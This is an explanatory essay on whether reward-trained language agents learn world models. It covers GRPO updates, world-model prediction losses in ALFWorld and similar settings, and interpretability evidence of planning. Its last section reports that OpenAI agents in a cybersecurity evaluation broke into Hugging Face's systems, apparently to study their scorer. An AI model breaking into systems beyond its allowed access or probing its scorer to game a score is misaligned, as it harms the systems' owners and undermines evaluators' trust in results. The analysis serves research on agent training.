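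A language-model agent trained by reward alone is not clearly model-free or model-based. The reward training usually uses a policy-gradient method with no world model, which suggests the agent is model-free. But pretraining text contains many examples of actions and their results, from stories in which a dropped glass breaks to logs of computer commands and their output. To predict the next token of a command's output, the network has to predict what the command did. Pretraining therefore pushes the network to learn what actions do, even though nobody built a separate transition model. Reward training might then improve that knowledge, leave it unchanged or weaken it.

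### One update, step by step

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, trained small language models in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent perceives and acts on through text. One of their baselines is GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, which works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task eight times. At each turn it reads a description of what it can see, writes out some reasoning and chooses an action, such as "go to countertop 1". The simulator replies with a description of the result.
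2. A program gives each attempt 10 points if the agent finished the task and 0 if it didn't.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage, $A$.
4. An update to the weights makes the text that the agent wrote more likely in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely in attempts with a negative one.

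If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 2.5 and the standard deviation 4.33, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Leaving out the safeguards that keep each update small, the loss for one attempt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\sum_t A\,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $a_t$ is what the agent wrote at turn $t$, and $h_t$ is the instruction and recent history.

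The simulator's replies are part of $h_t$, but the loss has no term for predicting them. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the update, even though the agent may have just seen the results of 400 actions. Reward can still improve predictions indirectly. The agent's written reasoning is part of $a_t$, so if correct forecasts in the reasoning tend to lead to success, the update makes similar reasoning more likely.

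### What pretraining supplies

How much a network has already learned about an environment depends on how closely the environment resembles its pretraining text. Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured this by perplexity in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025). A perplexity of 7 means that the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated shopping site, use ordinary language, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a perplexity between 6 and 12 on their text. Its perplexity was 164 on Sokoban boards written as rows of symbols, even though each square has only seven possible contents.

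In ALFWorld and WebShop, reward training made agents more likely both to solve a task on a single try and to solve it at least once in eight tries. In Sokoban, it raised success on a single try from 16.3% to 25.6% but lowered success in at least one of eight tries from 47.3% to 34.0%. The agent had settled on a narrower range of solutions without finding many better ones.

Part of the agent's difficulty was in reading the board. When Chen and colleagues added the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the text, reward training reached a 52.7% success rate on a single try. The coordinates gave the agent the current state, but no information about what a push would do. Training the agent to predict the next state from its own play, before any reward training, raised the rate to 59.8%. This prediction stage had a much larger effect in FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid of ice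 and holes. Coordinates raised success there from 22.1% to 27.6%, and adding the prediction stage raised it to 70.9%.

### Before and after reward training

Lu and colleagues ran the most direct test of what reward adds. In each of 256 unseen ALFWorld situations, they gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model the history, an action and eight possible next observations to choose from. The seven wrong answers were the results of other actions in the same situation, so knowing what the house generally looked like wasn't enough to pick the right one. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

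| Model | Correct next observation | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 28% | 4% |
| After reward training | 22% | 70% |
| After reward training with an added prediction loss | 42% | 78% |

Reward training made the agent about 17 times as successful at the tasks but no better at predicting what its actions would do. It may have made the predictions worse. Accuracy fell from 28% to 22%, a difference of about 15 cases out of 256, which could be chance, but the model's perplexity on the true next observations also rose, from 1.81 to 1.98.

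An agent can probably complete many household tasks through habits, such as searching the most likely cupboards first, without knowing much about exactly what the next description will contain. The knowledge may instead have survived in a form the test did not detect. Reward training does not train a network to state what the simulator will output next, so the network might get worse at answering such questions while its choices still depended on good predictions. A probe, or the kind of questioning in Richens and colleagues' proof, could distinguish these two possibilities. The result comes from one small model in one environment, so it is weak evidence about the much larger agents that companies now deploy.

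### Adding prediction on purpose

Several groups have trained language agents to predict as well as to act. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts from recorded expert behaviour. At each point in a recording, it tries several actions the expert didn't take and observes the results. An agent learning to book flights might enter an invalid date and get an error message, which it would never see in a record of successful bookings. The agent then learns to predict these results token by token, without any reward, before learning to imitate the expert.

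Across eight environments, including travel planning, web navigation and software tool use, this beat imitation alone. The gain reached 18.4 percentage points for one model in WebShop but was about one point for some models answering questions with a search engine. Kai Zhang and colleagues then trained agents with GRPO in three of the environments. Agents that had first learned to predict finished ahead of those that had only imitated experts in every case, though the gap grew in some cases and shrank in others. Agents trained on reward directly after pretraining did worst.

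*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent without expert recordings. The agent reasons about an action, predicts the next state in writing, and gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is close enough in meaning to what happened. A separate network judges closeness by turning both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. For tool outputs in τ²-Bench, where the agent serves simulated customers, the reward instead measures how much the wording overlaps. GRPO trains the agent first on these predictions and then, in the usual way, on task success.

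In ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 81.0% when trained only on reward for task success, and 87.9% when trained first on prediction and then on task reward. In τ²-Bench, the figures were 38.0% and 43.7%. Prediction training alone reached 38.8% there, slightly more than task reward alone. The rate of invalid tool calls also fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

Next-state accuracy rose from 17% to 76% in ALFWorld by the automatic measure, and from 11% to 67% according to human judges who didn't know which model had made each prediction. These gains came from prediction training, so they don't contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that accuracy didn't improve after training on task reward.

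How the loss treats irrelevant detail makes a large difference. When Yu and colleagues used the same data to teach exact wording, the agent completed 2.8% of ALFWorld tasks, and later reward training brought it only to 80.4%, no better than reward alone. Lu and colleagues ran into the same problem with WebShop's random product codes. Their method adds a prediction loss to each reward update:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \left(1 - \frac{\bar{R}}{R_{\max}}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}}$$

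The weight on the prediction loss depends on the average score $\bar{R}$ for the group of attempts, and is larger on tasks where the agent is doing badly. For a token to which the network gave probability $p$, the loss is $1-p$ instead of the usual $-\log p$. If a product code has a probability of 0.001, this loss pushes the network towards it about a thousand times less strongly than the usual one would. The loss also excludes tokens that the network predicts with a probability above 0.2. With the usual loss, success in ALFWorld was 68.5%, compared with 70.0% from reward alone.

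### Writing the forecast down

The agents of Lu and colleagues act as before once training is over, without generating any forecasts of the simulator's replies. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, wanted the agent to write a forecast before each action and use it. Their 2-billion-parameter model goes through three stages:

- It continues pretraining on a huge collection of agents' records, into which the researchers have inserted summaries of what happened next and estimates of the chance of success.
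- It learns from examples to write such forecasts in a fixed format.
- It learns by reinforcement, with rewards for task success, for naming milestones that later occur, and for giving accurate chances of success.

If the agent states a chance $q$ and the outcome is $I$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), the reward for accuracy is

$$I - (q - I)^2$$

Suppose the true chance is 0.6. An agent that outputs 0.6 gets an average reward of 0.36, and one that outputs 0.9 gets 0.27, so overconfidence lowers the reward. The method needs this penalty because it also uses $q$ as a reward for each action. Without the penalty, the agent could raise its reward just by outputting high confidence.

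On seven question sets that the agent answers with a search engine, the full method averaged 50.6%, compared with 46.1% for ordinary fine-tuning followed by task reward. On competition mathematics, it averaged 29.5%, compared with 28.0%.

Agents that learned the forecast format without the first stage produced forecasts that looked reasonable but were often wrong. After reward training, they scored 47.0% on search and 28.0% on mathematics, hardly better than agents that made no forecasts. Agents that went through the first stage but never wrote forecasts scored 45.2% on search after reward training, slightly below the ordinary agents. Agents that went through the first stage and also wrote forecasts scored 49.1% on search when reward training used only the ordinary task reward. The differences are a few points, but they suggest that predictive training helped the final search agent mainly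 when the agent wrote down its predictions.

### What the gains imply

A prediction loss should have added little if reward alone had already taught the agents everything they needed to know about the consequences of their actions for their tasks. The table compares similar agents trained with and without this loss. Both of the agents in Chen and colleagues' comparison received coordinates.

| Source | Task | Without prediction training | With it |
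|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 1.5-billion-parameter model | ALFWorld | 70.0% | 77.9% |
| Lu and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | ALFWorld | 81.0% | 87.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | τ²-Bench | 38.0% | 43.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Sokoban | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | FrozenLake | 27.6% | 70.9% |
| Xuan Zhang and colleagues | Search questions | 46.1% | 50.6% |

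Most of the improvement in ALFWorld depended on learning which result follows which action, rather than on extra training on text. Success reached 77.9% with the original data, but only 72.2% when Lu and colleagues shuffled the data so that actions no longer matched their results, and 69.8% when they used random tokens as targets. At these training budgets, agents trained by reward alone had not learned as good a world model as they could use.

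That doesn't show that it never would. With a stronger reward-training method, Lu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent already completed 90.8% of the ALFWorld tasks, and adding the prediction loss raised this to 91.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Larger models don't always gain less, though. Yu and colleagues found that an older 7-billion-parameter model struggled to turn better predictions into better decisions in τ²-Bench, while two more capable models improved substantially.

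The largest gain has a different explanation. One 3-billion-parameter model completed 4.0% of WebShop tasks after GRPO alone and 62.2% when Lu and colleagues added the prediction loss. With GRPO alone, it succeeded so rarely that most groups of attempts gave it nothing to learn from, but with the prediction loss it could learn from the result of every action. After some training on those results, it began to succeed often enough to learn from reward too. Prediction helped this agent start learning, but that doesn't establish that the trained agent uses a world model to choose its actions. As with MR.Q, which learned to predict but never planned, the benefit may come from better internal features.

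### Planning inside a language model

A language model can plan in its written reasoning, where people can read the plan. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning to predict an environment's responses began to forecast the results of its commands before running them. In one task, fixing a mail server, it correctly predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before it checked its routing rules. Changing those rules would therefore not help, so the model changed the list of recipients instead. Before this training, the model had predicted the opposite order and run out of time. Across a set of computer tasks, on turns where the model made an explicit forecast, the share of correct forecasts rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. Here too, the model was trained to predict, so the result doesn't show what task reward alone would produce.

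Written forecasts don't reveal everything a network computes, and a network might plan without writing anything. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found evidence of such planning in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it completed the rhyme with a line ending in "rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model had written the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

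This resembles the Sokoban experiments, in which changing one arrow led the agent to build a new route. The model adapted the whole line to the altered ending, so the activity worked as a plan. But the plan concerned the model's own words, which it controls completely, so choosing a rhyme in advance didn't require predicting how a web page or a customer would respond. The study also examined a finished model, so it doesn't show whether pretraining or later training produced the planning. The researchers traced the computation through a simplified replacement for parts of the network, and this method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

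### Agents that investigate their score

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in a *Brief independent investigation* published that August. It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

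These agents were reasoning about where their score came from. An agent would have to do the same to tell whether its reward follows the magic box or the camera. But an agent might study a scorer either to fake a good result or to find out what the task requires, so METR's finding doesn't settle whether trained agents aim for reward itself.

Pretrained agents can reach such behaviour more easily than agents that start from nothing. In the earlier example of a ten-step sequence, each correct action had a probability of 0.01. A language model's pretraining text includes descriptions of how tests work and how intruders get into computers. If training on that text raised the probability of each correct action to 0.5, the agent would complete the sequence about once in a thousand tries, often enough for reward training to strengthen it. The agent could also work out the sequence in its reasoning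 without ever having been rewarded for it.

The conduct METR found during an evaluation doesn't show whether earlier rewards had reinforced something similar or whether the agents drew on pretraining and the situation in front of them. An apparent motive also doesn't show what the networks computed. An agent can write that it wants to understand a scorer, and act accordingly, whether it compared the predicted results of several plans or followed the first one that came up.
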